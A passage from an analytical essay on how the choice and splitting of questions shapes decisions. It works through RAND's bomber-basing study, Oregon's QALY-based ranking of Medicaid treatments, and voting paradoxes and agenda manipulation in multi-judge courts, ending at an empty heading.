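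Most of this work was calculation on self-contained subquestions, such as how much fuel a bomber needs for a given route, how much damage a bomb does and what a base costs to build. But the team had no formula for deciding to include attacks on the bases, to assume Soviet commanders would adapt their plans to each system, or to count targets destroyed rather than bombers bought. It did not have to invent the winning option from scratch, because the Air Force already planned to use overseas bases in much the same way for its heavy bombers.

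### The same figures under the original question

If the team had asked only where to build overseas operating bases, its figures would have favoured sites close to the targets but outside the Arctic, where construction could cost at least five times as much. Distance from supplies in the United States would have mattered little in peacetime.

A slightly broader question, about the cheapest way to use overseas bases, would have led to the team's recommendation. Operating a wing from a main base abroad added more than 50 per cent to the wing's peacetime cost, while refuelling there added about 15 per cent. The team noted that adding refuelling facilities was much cheaper even if one ignored vulnerability.

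But cost per wing leaves out how often the bombers can attack. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered the possibility that a force based overseas could make more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home. The team tested a factor of two in the final report.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a wing at home costs 1 unit before refuelling and makes one strike in a given period:

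- With overseas refuelling it costs 1.15 units, which gives 1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87 strikes per unit of cost.
- From an overseas operating base it costs 1.5 units but makes two strikes, which gives 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 strikes per unit.

Overseas operating bases therefore provide about 50 per cent more strikes for the money if nobody attacks them. They lose this advantage if attacks reduce their strikes by more than about 35 per cent compared with the other system. The team expected most of the bombers under the Air Force's plan to be seriously damaged on the ground. After including Soviet attacks, it found that the home-based system destroyed targets faster for the same budget, even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often.

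| Question | What the figures favour |
|---|---|
| Where should overseas operating bases go? | Sites near the targets, outside the Arctic |
| What is the cheapest way to use overseas bases? | Home bases with overseas refuelling |
| What gives the most strikes for the money if nobody attacks the bases? | Overseas operating bases |
| What destroys the targets most cheaply under Soviet attack? | Home bases with overseas refuelling |

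This supports the claim that the choice of question can decide the answer, but the new question was not the only way to reach the team's recommendation. Asking the wrong question can also resemble using a wrong number, because leaving out attacks on the bases has the same effect as assuming that the Soviet Union will drop no bombs on them. For atomic bombs, that assumption was correct until 1949. If the original model had a place for that number, a planner who updated it each year could have reached the team's conclusion without any special insight.

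### Did the question come before the calculations?

In a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, which Rowen quotes in the collection by Zarate and Sokolski, Wohlstetter wrote that the team did not begin with any theory about SAC's vulnerability. Its theory of deterrence grew out of two years of detailed work on things such as equipment, radar warning, flight routes and supplies. This fits Simon's view that the structure of a problem emerges during the work. The distance American bombers must fly to reach Soviet territory also gives a rough idea of how far Soviet bombers must fly to reach the American bases, so an ordinary calculation could have prompted the new question.

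Other recollections put the insight earlier. Rowen, a co-author of the study, writes that the team "quickly realized" the planned bases were within reach of Soviet bombers. Wohlstetter's story about the weekend also suggests that he saw the breadth of the problem at the start. These accounts are compatible if he saw early that the problem was large and found out later which part mattered most. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) shows that the researchers were discussing vulnerable bases well before the final report. It also links the choice of bases to the choice of targets, so the researchers were already looking beyond construction.

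The Air Force may have overlooked the danger. Wohlstetter told the OSD Historical Office that he had read the congressional hearings in which the Air Force and the Navy argued about bombers and aircraft carriers. They debated whether SAC could get through Soviet defences, but nobody asked whether it would survive an attack on the ground. He thought the Navy would have raised this if it had noticed it, since it was looking for weaknesses in the Air Force's case.

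The 1954 report, however, describes an Air Force plan to fly bombers away from threatened bases at home, and more than $3 billion for defences that would mainly protect bases overseas. The Air Force had developed its strategy when the Soviet Union had few atomic weapons. It had considered the danger to its bases but gave it too little weight for the later 1950s. Part of what the team achieved was therefore to improve the estimate for a subquestion that somebody had already asked.

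The case gives some support to the premise that choosing questions takes broad knowledge. The team included economists and an aeronautical engineer, and it consulted physicists, intelligence analysts and Air Force officers. But many people in the armed services also had broad knowledge of bombers and bases and had not reached the same conclusion. Wohlstetter explained the difference by saying that an outside adviser has time to ask whether the questions are the right ones, while officials spend most of their time keeping things going.

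### What the new question left out

In most of their comparisons, Wohlstetter and his colleagues assumed that SAC's task was to destroy Soviet industry. They acknowledged that overseas operating bases had an advantage in disrupting the movement of enemy forces and supplies, because the bombers could respond faster to changing needs. That task was important because SAC was, according to Zarate, America's main military protection against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and Europeans facing an invasion might have cared more about delaying the Soviet army than about destroying factories.

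In its comparison, the team also assumed a two-sided atomic war. It admitted that it did not reliably know what Soviet forces would be able to do in 1956, so it varied the number of bombs and aircraft they might commit. This tested an assumption about Soviet capabilities but not about Soviet intentions. Someone who thought a surprise attack very unlikely could accept every figure and still give more weight to what the bases did in peacetime.

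A similar dispute followed Wohlstetter's 1959 article on deterrence, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. In *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* (1959), Major General Dale O. Smith agreed that overseas bases were increasingly vulnerable to missiles but denied that this made them less valuable, pointing out that bases at home were becoming more vulnerable too. Wohlstetter replied in RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases* that overseas bases were indispensable and that he had dealt at length with only one of their functions, supporting the deterrent force. This answers the charge that he wanted to abandon them, but it also means that a government could not decide the future of its bases from his analysis alone, since they had other military, political and economic uses.

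The choice of period also affected the answer. The 1954 report covered the bomber force of 1956 to 1961. Two months before it appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, concluded that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning, leaving too little time to fly the bombers away. They thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade.

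### What the Air Force did, and how people remember it

The Air Force changed its plans, but it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the study. Wohlstetter recalled giving about ninety briefings. Zarate writes that the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion by late 1953, while Rowen says it had accepted the recommendation and begun to carry it out by the end of 1955. The 1954 report confirms that the Air Force by then intended to operate some medium bombers from home and refuel them overseas. But it attributes the changes under way to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons and does not claim credit for them. The study and the stockpile may both have contributed, since the briefings could have helped officers see what the stockpile meant for their bases.

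Later accounts exaggerate the break with earlier plans. Rowen writes that the team recommended stopping the elaborate overseas base-building programme. But in the report, Wohlstetter and colleagues kept all the planned sites and wanted additional coverage in places such as northeast Africa. They mainly wanted to change how the bombers used the bases.

The people who tell the story also had reasons to value it. Wohlstetter and Rowen were describing their own work, and Zarate admired that work. RAND taught the study as a case history in a course on military analysis, whose lectures appear in *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964). Looking back after fifty years, RAND said its greatest legacy was its ability to influence the Air Force's fundamental thinking. An organisation that sees its work this way is likely to retell its successful reframings and forget the unsuccessful ones and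 the studies that simply answered the question well.

This can make reframing look much more effective than it is. Suppose analysts change the question in 50 studies and get a better decision in 5 of them, while in another 50 they answer the original question and get a better decision in 25. If teachers pass on only the dramatic successes, students will hear about the 5 reframings and none of the 25 ordinary successes. A fair comparison would have to start with every study from a given period, taught or not.

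## Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

The RAND team could take its client's aim more or less for granted, but Oregon's officials had to decide which treatments Medicaid should cover when the state could not afford all of them. Medicaid is the public health insurance for poor Americans, which each state runs and the federal government helps to fund. From 1989 the officials tried to decide by splitting the question into thousands of small ones.

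*The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) traces the idea of ranking treatments to the death of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia. In 1987 the Oregon legislature stopped Medicaid from paying for organ transplants. Later that year, Howard died without the bone marrow transplant he needed, and his death was heavily publicised. John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician and president of the state senate, saw that Medicaid was refusing life-saving care while paying for less effective treatment of less serious conditions. Also, only 57 per cent of Oregonians below the poverty line qualified for Medicaid.

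A state that is short of money can remove people from Medicaid, pay doctors less or cover fewer treatments. Kitzhaber thought removing people was the worst choice and paying doctors less would drive them away. Under his 1989 law, everyone below the poverty line would qualify for Medicaid, and an independent commission would rank treatments by importance. The legislature would decide how far down the list the state could afford to pay, but could not reorder it.

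### How the commission split the question

The fullest account of the method is a 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. Terdal (2024) reproduces it in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, a submission to the state legislature. The commission had eleven members, five of them doctors. With the help of fifty groups of practitioners, it matched medical conditions with treatments, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix. It first listed about 1,600 pairs and later merged them into 709.

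For each pair the commission wanted to know the cost of treatment (C), how many years the benefit would last (D), and the "net benefit" (NB), meaning the improvement in a typical patient's quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). It then ranked the pairs by

C ÷ (NB × D)

Dividing a treatment's cost by its benefit gives the cost of one year of life in full health, or *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), and Oregon ranked the treatments with the lowest cost per QALY first. In *Oregon Priority Setting Process*, Hadorn cites the standard argument for this method, which is that it produces the most health for a given budget.

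The commission calculated the net benefit from two sets of answers. Practitioners estimated how likely a patient was to be healthy, dead or somewhere in between after five years, with and without treatment. A telephone survey measured how bad people thought the states in between were. According to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the OTA evaluation, interviewers made about 4,500 calls to complete 1,001 interviews. They asked people to imagine having a problem permanently, such as an itchy rash or trouble sleeping, and to rate life with it from 0, "as bad as death", to 100.

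The OTA worked through the example of surgery for chronic ear infection. Practitioners expected the following after five years:

| State after five years | Value | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1.000 | 50% | 91% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Trouble learning, and limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |

Multiplying each chance by its value and adding the results gives 0.721 without treatment and 0.962 with it, so the net benefit is 0.241. Surgery cost $1,500, and the benefit would last 69 years, until age 75. The formula gives 1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69), or about $90 per QALY.

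Most of that benefit comes from an estimate that 15 per cent of untreated patients would be dead within five years, which seems very high for an ear infection. If the figure were 1 per cent, as for treated patients, and the others were in perfect health, the net benefit would fall to 0.101 and the cost would rise to about $215 per QALY. The commission does not seem to have relied on the estimate later. It defined a condition as fatal if at least 1 per cent of untreated patients would die, but classed this pair among the nonfatal conditions.

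### Why the first list looked wrong

The commission released a draft list in May 1990 that soon became notorious for ranking tooth capping above surgery for appendicitis. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the commission's staff, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that treatment for teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately expensive treatments for very serious conditions. They write that the list conflicted with every commissioner's judgment. *Priority setting in health care*, a comparison of eight countries, attributes the change of method to public outcry instead.

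Invented figures show how such an ordering can arise:

| | Capping a tooth | Removing an appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $60 | $6,000 |
| Net benefit | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Duration | 10 years | 50 years |
| QALYs gained | 0.5 | 47.5 |
| Cost per QALY | $120 | $126 |

An appendectomy does 95 times as much good as capping a tooth but costs 100 times as much, so capping the tooth ranks higher. The state could cap 100 teeth for the price of one appendectomy, and under the formula, their combined benefit is slightly greater than that of saving a life.

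The physician David Hadorn argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991 that the outcry arose because cost-effectiveness conflicted with the "rule of rescue", the strong feeling that one must save an identifiable person whose life is in danger if there is any way to do so. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* traces the phrase to the ethicist Albert Jonsen, who had observed in 1986 that officials judge treatments by efficiency until a life is at stake. On this view, the formula would have caused offence however good its data were. Jonsen, though, was not sure that the feeling should prevail. He called the compulsion to rescue "more instinctive than rational", as quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*.

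DiPrete and Coffman similarly conclude that such a formula can measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. This goes too far, because the net benefit of treating a fatal condition is much larger than that of straightening a crooked tooth. But the formula gives seriousness no further weight, so a low enough price can make up for a very small benefit.

Others replied that the data were at fault. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) compared Oregon's lists with the state's own cost-effectiveness figures and with estimates from published economic studies. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The 1990 list had a correlation of 0.99 with Oregon's figures, so the commission had applied its formula almost exactly. Its correlation with the published estimates was −0.08, so if those estimates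 were roughly right, the 1990 list was almost unrelated to the treatments' actual cost-effectiveness. The commission dropped the formula for the 1991 list, which agreed better with the published estimates (0.39).

The OTA found many problems with the inputs. The commission had sorted costs into just 14 bands and used the midpoint of each band as the cost. More than a third of the survey responses were inconsistent. Losing consciousness from seizures or coma reduced the value of a person's life by only 0.114, while trouble sleeping reduced it by 0.248. In the Californian survey that Oregon had adapted, losing consciousness reduced it by 0.407.

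Better data would have corrected many odd placements, but the objection of principle would remain. In the invented example, reducing the benefit of a capped tooth from 0.05 to 0.02 raises its cost to $300 per QALY, so it ranks well below the appendectomy. If the price then fell to $20, the capped tooth would rank above the appendectomy again. A defender of the formula could rightly say that this does no harm when the life-saving operation is cheap, since the order matters only near the funding line and any sensible budget would cover both treatments. That defense doesn't apply to expensive operations like the transplant Coby Howard needed.

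The survey also never asked respondents whether they agreed with the trade-offs their answers implied, a problem that more accurate answers would not have solved. "How bad is it to have acne?" is a self-contained subquestion, and interviewers told respondents only that their answers would help the commission plan future health programmes. Being overweight or having acne took 0.215 off the value of life. Under the formula, relieving five people of this problem was therefore worth slightly more than saving one person's life for the same number of years (5 × 0.215 = 1.075). Researchers can ask people directly how many improvements of one kind equal another, but according to the appendix, they seldom use this method and some people find it offensive.

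### Categories first, then corrections by hand

For the second list, which appeared in May 1991, the commission began with 17 broad categories. It put treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery first, maternity care second, and treatments that bring little or no improvement last. The members scored each category separately, compared and revised their scores, and settled the final order by discussion. They drew on 12 public hearings and 47 community meetings. Within each category they ranked pairs by net benefit, leaving out cost. Finally they went through the list line by line and moved items that seemed out of place. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 of the 709 pairs.

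Staff believed that this last step had moved about a quarter of the pairs. The OTA compared the list before and after and found that 53 per cent of the pairs had shifted by at least 25 lines and 24 per cent by at least 100. Some pairs shifted only because others were moved, but the commissioners had changed the list much more than they realised.

Some moves clearly corrected mistakes. The commissioners moved medical treatment for hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure in people with liver disease that many doctors regard as untreatable, from line 166 to line 606. They moved treatment for lice and similar infestations from 662 to 434, which makes sense for a cheap remedy that also protects other people. But their moves also brought cost back into the ranking, just after they had removed it from the formula. Of the 25 most expensive pairs, at $100,000 or more, 15 dropped by at least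 100 lines.

Despite this reshuffling, only 60 pairs crossed the funding line, 30 in each direction. The commissioners' judgment therefore changed the ranking much more than it changed what patients would receive. The effect on patients depended on where the line was. At line 500, the same moves would have changed the status of 102 pairs.

### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to depart from the ordinary Medicaid rules. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it, saying the plan would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. According to the letters that Terdal reproduces, the ranking rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's.

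Such a premise could enter the ranking through the survey. Respondents' ratings took 0.373 off the value of a year of life for someone who has to use a walker or a wheelchair. Suppose a treatment saves people who will then live for 40 years. If they recover fully, saving each person counts as 40 QALYs. If they need a wheelchair, it counts as 40 × 0.627, or about 25, so saving them looks like much worse value. The same rating makes treatments that restore the ability to walk look more valuable, because they reverse that 0.373 loss. Removing the rating would protect disabled people who need their lives saved, but would also hide much of the benefit of treating a disability.

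Sullivan's department pointed out that people without a disability systematically underrate life with one. The commission's own report acknowledged that people who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than people who had not. Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey's influence on the ranking was real but limited. The department responded with Oregon's own statistical analysis, which showed that replacing all the survey's values with a constant of 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 lines, and one by 161.

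The department also objected to particular lines. The state would pay for liver transplants for cirrhosis (line 366) unless alcohol had caused the disease (line 690), and the department saw no medical reason for the difference.

Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the refusal somewhat questionable and reports that some Oregonians suspected that President Bush did not want to be known as the "rationing president" in an election year. Those suspicions may be right, but they do not rebut the point about the survey.

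The commission removed the survey results. According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal officials would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners had to supply all other considerations themselves. *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* states that after a computer had sorted the lines on those two factors, the commissioners adjusted about 75 per cent of them by hand. The attempt to remove value judgments from the formula had moved them into this manual step, which left fewer reasons on record.

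Bodenheimer reports that 85 per cent of the items ended up in almost the same place as before, even though the method was entirely different. If the subquestions had determined the result, the new list should have looked quite different. The same commission corrected both lists until they looked right, so the agreement suggests that the commission had a fairly stable overall view of what mattered, and that this view shaped the list more than either set of subquestions did.

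### The list in use

The Clinton administration approved the plan on 19 March 1993 and coverage began on 1 February 1994, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. Within three years Oregon's Medicaid program had gained more than 100,000 members, and Bodenheimer found few serious complaints about the list, partly because it rationed very little. Most treatments below the line did not work well, and they accounted for only about 10 per cent of medical spending.

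The list was also less binding than it looked. Doctors sometimes chose a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose illness was below it. The state enforced the ranking strictly only for the 13 per cent of members whose doctors it paid directly. The rest belonged to health plans that received a fixed sum per member and could pay for any treatment they chose. The list was supposed to replace the rule of rescue, but one of these plans still followed that rule when it approved a $75,000 course of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant, unproven and below the line, for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour.

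In 2006 the commission worked out a new method. It gave each of nine categories a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care, and scored every pair as

category weight × (healthy years + suffering + effects on others + vulnerability + complications prevented) × effectiveness × need for medical services

Some of these terms cover things the 1990 formula had omitted, such as effects on other people, and others reverse earlier judgments. A condition now gained points if it affected vulnerable people. The commission's examples included people dependent on alcohol, whose liver transplants had been near the bottom of the 1991 list. The commission used cost only to break ties. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) reports that commissioners had to adjust fewer than 5 per cent of lines by hand, compared with more than 70 per cent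 under the earlier method. They had in effect built many of their past corrections into the formula. DiPrete and Coffman expected the new ranking to look very different but to leave almost the same services unfunded.

### Where the value judgments came in

Framing the question involved the most far-reaching judgments. Kitzhaber's law addressed how to spend a Medicaid budget, not how large the budget should be. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) objected that Oregon already ranked forty-fifth among the states in the share of its budget that went to Medicaid. Spending more was an option that nobody ranking treatments could choose, like moving the houses uphill in the flood wall example. The law's supporters had at first expected the list to set a minimum for all Oregonians, but the state only ever used it for people on public insurance, so the legislators who decided how much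 of the list to fund were unlikely to be subject to its limits themselves.

Ranking treatments instead of patients was another framing choice. It prevented officials from favouring one person over another with the same diagnosis, but it also ignored large differences in how much each would benefit. The 1990 draft assumed that the aim was to get the most health per dollar, whoever received it. Many people at the community meetings had spoken in favour of equal access and compassion towards the dying, but the formula left out both aims. People often forget to list objectives they care about, even when they aren't rushed.

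Splitting the ranking into smaller questions brought in judgments that looked like technical details. The commission could rank liver transplants for drinkers below those for other patients with cirrhosis only because it had split the disease by cause into two condition-treatment pairs. A recurrent illness could count as either acute or chronic, and the choice might move it a long way up or down the list. Asking the general public, rather than people with disabilities, to rate disabilities was a decision about whose experience should count.

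The rule for combining the answers probably affected the ranking more than any of the answers did. Replacing every survey value with a constant would have moved about 17 per cent of the pairs by 30 lines or more, while the hand corrections moved 53 per cent by 25 or more. These figures come from different calculations, and the survey was only one of the inputs, but the commissioners probably still had more influence on Oregon's list than the people who answered the telephone survey.

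This supports step 5 of the objection, that whoever chooses the questions brings in their own values, but it also shows that splitting a moral question can help reveal those values. The OTA credited Oregon with opening coverage decisions to public debate and exposing underlying disagreements, such as whether the average person's values should count for more than those of people who depend heavily on medical care. Sullivan's lawyers could test the effect of the survey and compare line 366 with line 690 because the commission had published its numbers and its ranking. In 2024 Terdal was still citing the 1992 letters when he thanked a legislative committee for backing a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

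Bodenheimer also argues that other states had removed thousands of families from Medicaid with little or no fuss, while Oregon, which was adding people, drew national outrage because it had written its priorities down. But public argument does not guarantee that the right people take part. About two-thirds of the people at the community meetings worked in health care, and only 5 per cent were on Medicaid. Public argument also focuses on what the list contains, so critics could attack the rank of a transplant more easily than the size of the budget. The hand corrections remained obscure until the OTA reconstructed them.

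The list will soon lose its main function. The funding line has not moved since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*. In 2022 the state and the federal Medicaid agency agreed to remove the list from Oregon's special terms. The state first planned to keep the list by another legal route but later announced that it would phase it out from 1 January 2027, according to COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025), an article from an association of health plans. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that the federal agency confirmed in January 2026 that Oregon may no longer refuse a treatment because it ranks below the funding line.

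From 2027 Oregon will cover "medically necessary" services in the categories that federal law makes mandatory, as other states do. The Oregon Health Authority promises that members will not lose benefits because of the change, and that some will gain treatment for conditions such as fibromyalgia. But someone still has to decide which services are necessary, and Bodenheimer observed in 1997 that most American insurers left this to their own medical directors. If Oregon does the same, patients may get more care, but anyone who suspects that the directors undervalue disabled people will have no single list to check.

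## Courts that vote issue by issue

Oregon's commissioners changed their method and their judgments at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the method alone mattered. Courts with several judges provide a cleaner test, because how a court divides a case can reverse the verdict even if no judge changes their mind.

### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, built a general theory on it. A plaintiff sues for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if a valid contract created an obligation and the defendant then breached it. Three judges see the case like this:

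| | Was there an obligation? | Was it breached? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. The defendant wins by two to one if they vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit generalize it to the *discursive dilemma*, in which a group can't always follow its members' votes on every connected question and still hold consistent views. Mongin (2012) treats the paradox and the dilemma as separate problems.

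Voting by issue can even produce a result that every voter opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two to one, although all three oppose the sacrifice. Splitting the question more finely can widen the gap between support for the conditions and support for the conclusion. If ten advisers each reject a different one of ten necessary conditions, every condition passes by nine to one, but no adviser accepts the conclusion.

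Splitting a question into issues can also make a claim harder to establish. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, retell a case that Kornhauser and Sager invented, in which a convicted man appeals on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly chosen jury. One judge accepts only the complaint about the confession, another only the one about the jury, and the third rejects both. The man loses two to one on each issue, but if the judges vote just on whether he was treated unfairly, he wins two to one.

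### Arizona v. Fulminante

The same thing happened in a real murder case, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1991. While in prison for another offence, Oreste Fulminante confessed to murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter. He confessed to Anthony Sarivola, a fellow inmate and secret FBI informant, who had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. He later confessed again, to Sarivola's future wife. An Arizona jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to death, but the state's supreme court ruled that the first confession was coerced and ordered a new trial without it.

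The justices in Washington faced three questions. Was the confession coerced? If so, did "harmless-error" analysis apply, which lets a conviction stand if the error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt? And if it did apply, was this error harmless? Fulminante should get a new trial if the confession was coerced and either the analysis did not apply or the error was not harmless. The opinions give these answers:

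| Justices | Coerced? | Does the analysis apply? | Harmless? | Result of their own views | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | New trial | New trial |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Conviction stands | New trial |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
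| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–3 | Conviction stands, 5–4 | New trial, 5–4 |

If each justice had voted on their own view of the whole case, Fulminante would have lost five to four. He won because Kennedy, who thought the confession was voluntary, accepted the majority's finding that it was not. Kennedy explained that no single majority agreed on all three issues and that he wanted to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. If he had followed his own analysis, the Court would have restored the conviction even though majorities had found that the confession was coerced and that using it was not harmless.

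The case has the same structure as the contract example. The last two questions can be merged: if the confession was coerced, does its use require a new trial? Five justices answered yes, White's group because they thought harmless-error analysis did not apply and Kennedy because he thought the error was not harmless. The four justices in White's group therefore accepted both steps towards a new trial, while Scalia accepted only the first and Kennedy only the second.

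Voting by issue also depended on justices answering a question that their own views made irrelevant. White and his three allies thought that a coerced confession always required a new trial, whether or not it was harmless. They considered whether this one was harmless only because they had been outvoted. If they had declined to answer, as Souter did, the justices would have voted three to one that it was harmless, and voting by issue would have upheld the conviction.

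Kennedy's vote was unusual. Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, looked at about 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice might have changed the result by deferring to colleagues on one issue. No justice did so in any of them, though Rogers found six other cases in which one apparently had. He was mainly concerned with *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* (1989), in which the justices had split in the same way. Four accepted both premises needed to make a state liable for clean-up costs, three accepted neither, and White and Scalia each accepted a different one. White deferred to the majority on the premise he rejected, which made the state liable. Scalia did not defer, and neither of them explained why.

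In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), the Court decided the case by counting the justices' votes on the outcome. Six justices thought a labour agency had made a rule improperly, and five thought such a mistake would invalidate the agency's order. Only two held both views, so the Court upheld the order by seven to two.

Rogers argues that a justice should never vote against their own analysis, because doing so makes the law less predictable. But a fixed practice of voting by issue could be just as predictable, so his argument is stronger against switching methods without explanation. In a blog post quoted in CA3blog's *Quality commentary on the panel-voting-paradox case*, the lawyer David Post writes that one would expect appellate courts to have settled on a procedure long ago. Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993) proposes that when the paradox arises, the judges should discuss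 it and hold a "metavote" on how to decide the case. By then, however, each judge can work out which method produces the verdict they prefer.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people has to judge at least four statements: P ("there was an obligation"), Q ("it was breached"), "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". One might want a procedure for turning the members' judgments into group judgments that meets these conditions:

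- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the members' verdicts on that statement, and depends on them in the same way for every statement.
- *Collective rationality*: the group accepts each statement or its denial (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts (deductive closure).

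No procedure can meet all these conditions, as the contract case shows. Of the three judges, two accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q". Under anonymity only the number of supporters matters, and under systematicity statements with equal support must be treated alike, so the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because "P and Q" follows from P and Q. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has rejected the denial. But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has rejected P.

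The argument extends to any larger odd number of people by adding them in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. With an even number, exactly half the group can accept "P and Q", in which case the group must accept both that statement and its denial, or neither.

A group therefore has to give something up, and it can give up universal domain if its members' views happen to follow a pattern. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. With an odd number of people, majority voting then reproduces the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent. The contract judges cannot line up like this, because the votes on P and Q would put Judge 3 in the middle, and Judge 3 is the only one who accepts liability.

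Giving up anonymity means letting one person decide, at least when a paradox arises. Giving up completeness means leaving some questions open. With *k* questions, the group can avoid contradiction by accepting only answers that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then reject each accepted answer, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that member's views are consistent. But with three questions and three judges, this rule requires unanimity, so the court in the contract case would decide nothing.

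The remaining option is to give up systematicity, for example by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion. The group then has to agree on which statements are premises, and List and Pettit point out that the statements themselves don't settle this. Someone who is surer that the defendant isn't liable than that there was a contract could reasonably start from the conclusion and reject a premise. Legal doctrine usually supplies the premises in a court, but a council or a person using AI tools often has no such doctrine.

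### Choosing the agenda

The theorem takes the list of statements as given. Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, asks what happens when somebody can choose it. In his example, the chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree. The chair removes that statement from the agenda and replaces it with two others:

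| Statement | First member | Second member | Third member | Board's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise (removed) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The economy will grow (added) | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| If the economy grows, prices will rise (added) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

The board approves both new statements, which together imply that prices will rise. The chair has reversed the conclusion without persuading anyone or misreporting a vote.

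Dietrich distinguishes three degrees of protection against this, assuming that the members' own views do not depend on the agenda. *Basic* protection means that the group reaches the same verdict on a statement whichever agenda it appears on. This requires independence, meaning that the group's verdict on each statement depends only on the members' verdicts on that statement. It also requires coherence, which roughly rules out procedures where lengthening the agenda always overturns an earlier set of verdicts. Basic protection would not stop the chair, because the statement about prices is not on the new agenda.

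*Full* protection also covers conclusions that the group accepts only by implication. It would stop the chair, but it requires independence for every statement whose truth the agenda could settle, and a stronger form of coherence. *Focal* protection covers only conclusions that every member supports. For procedures that respect unanimous opinion in the ordinary sense, it amounts to requiring the group to accept whatever every member's views imply, even if it isn't on the agenda. Voting by issue breaks this rule in the safety-device example, because the workers unanimously opposed the sacrifice.

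These protections severely restrict the choice of procedure. On an agenda with more than one real issue, a procedure that always gives complete and consistent results can provide full protection only if one member decides everything or the procedure ignores the members altogether. Combining basic and focal protection with respect for unanimity also leads to a dictator on almost every agenda with more than two issues, including the contract case.

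The main exception is a nested agenda, in which each statement implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 2 per cent", "by at most 3 per cent" and so on. Majority voting works in this case because it gives the view of the middle member. A planner can therefore safely have members vote on a single quantity at several thresholds, but few strategic or moral questions concern only one quantity.

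So no voting procedure is likely to make the choice of questions harmless in general. A group can still make manipulation harder by fixing the agenda before anyone knows how the members will vote, or by voting on the final conclusion as well as its premises. A vote on the conclusion would have exposed the central bank's chair, but the board would still have had to choose between its contradictory results.

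### Premises or conclusions?

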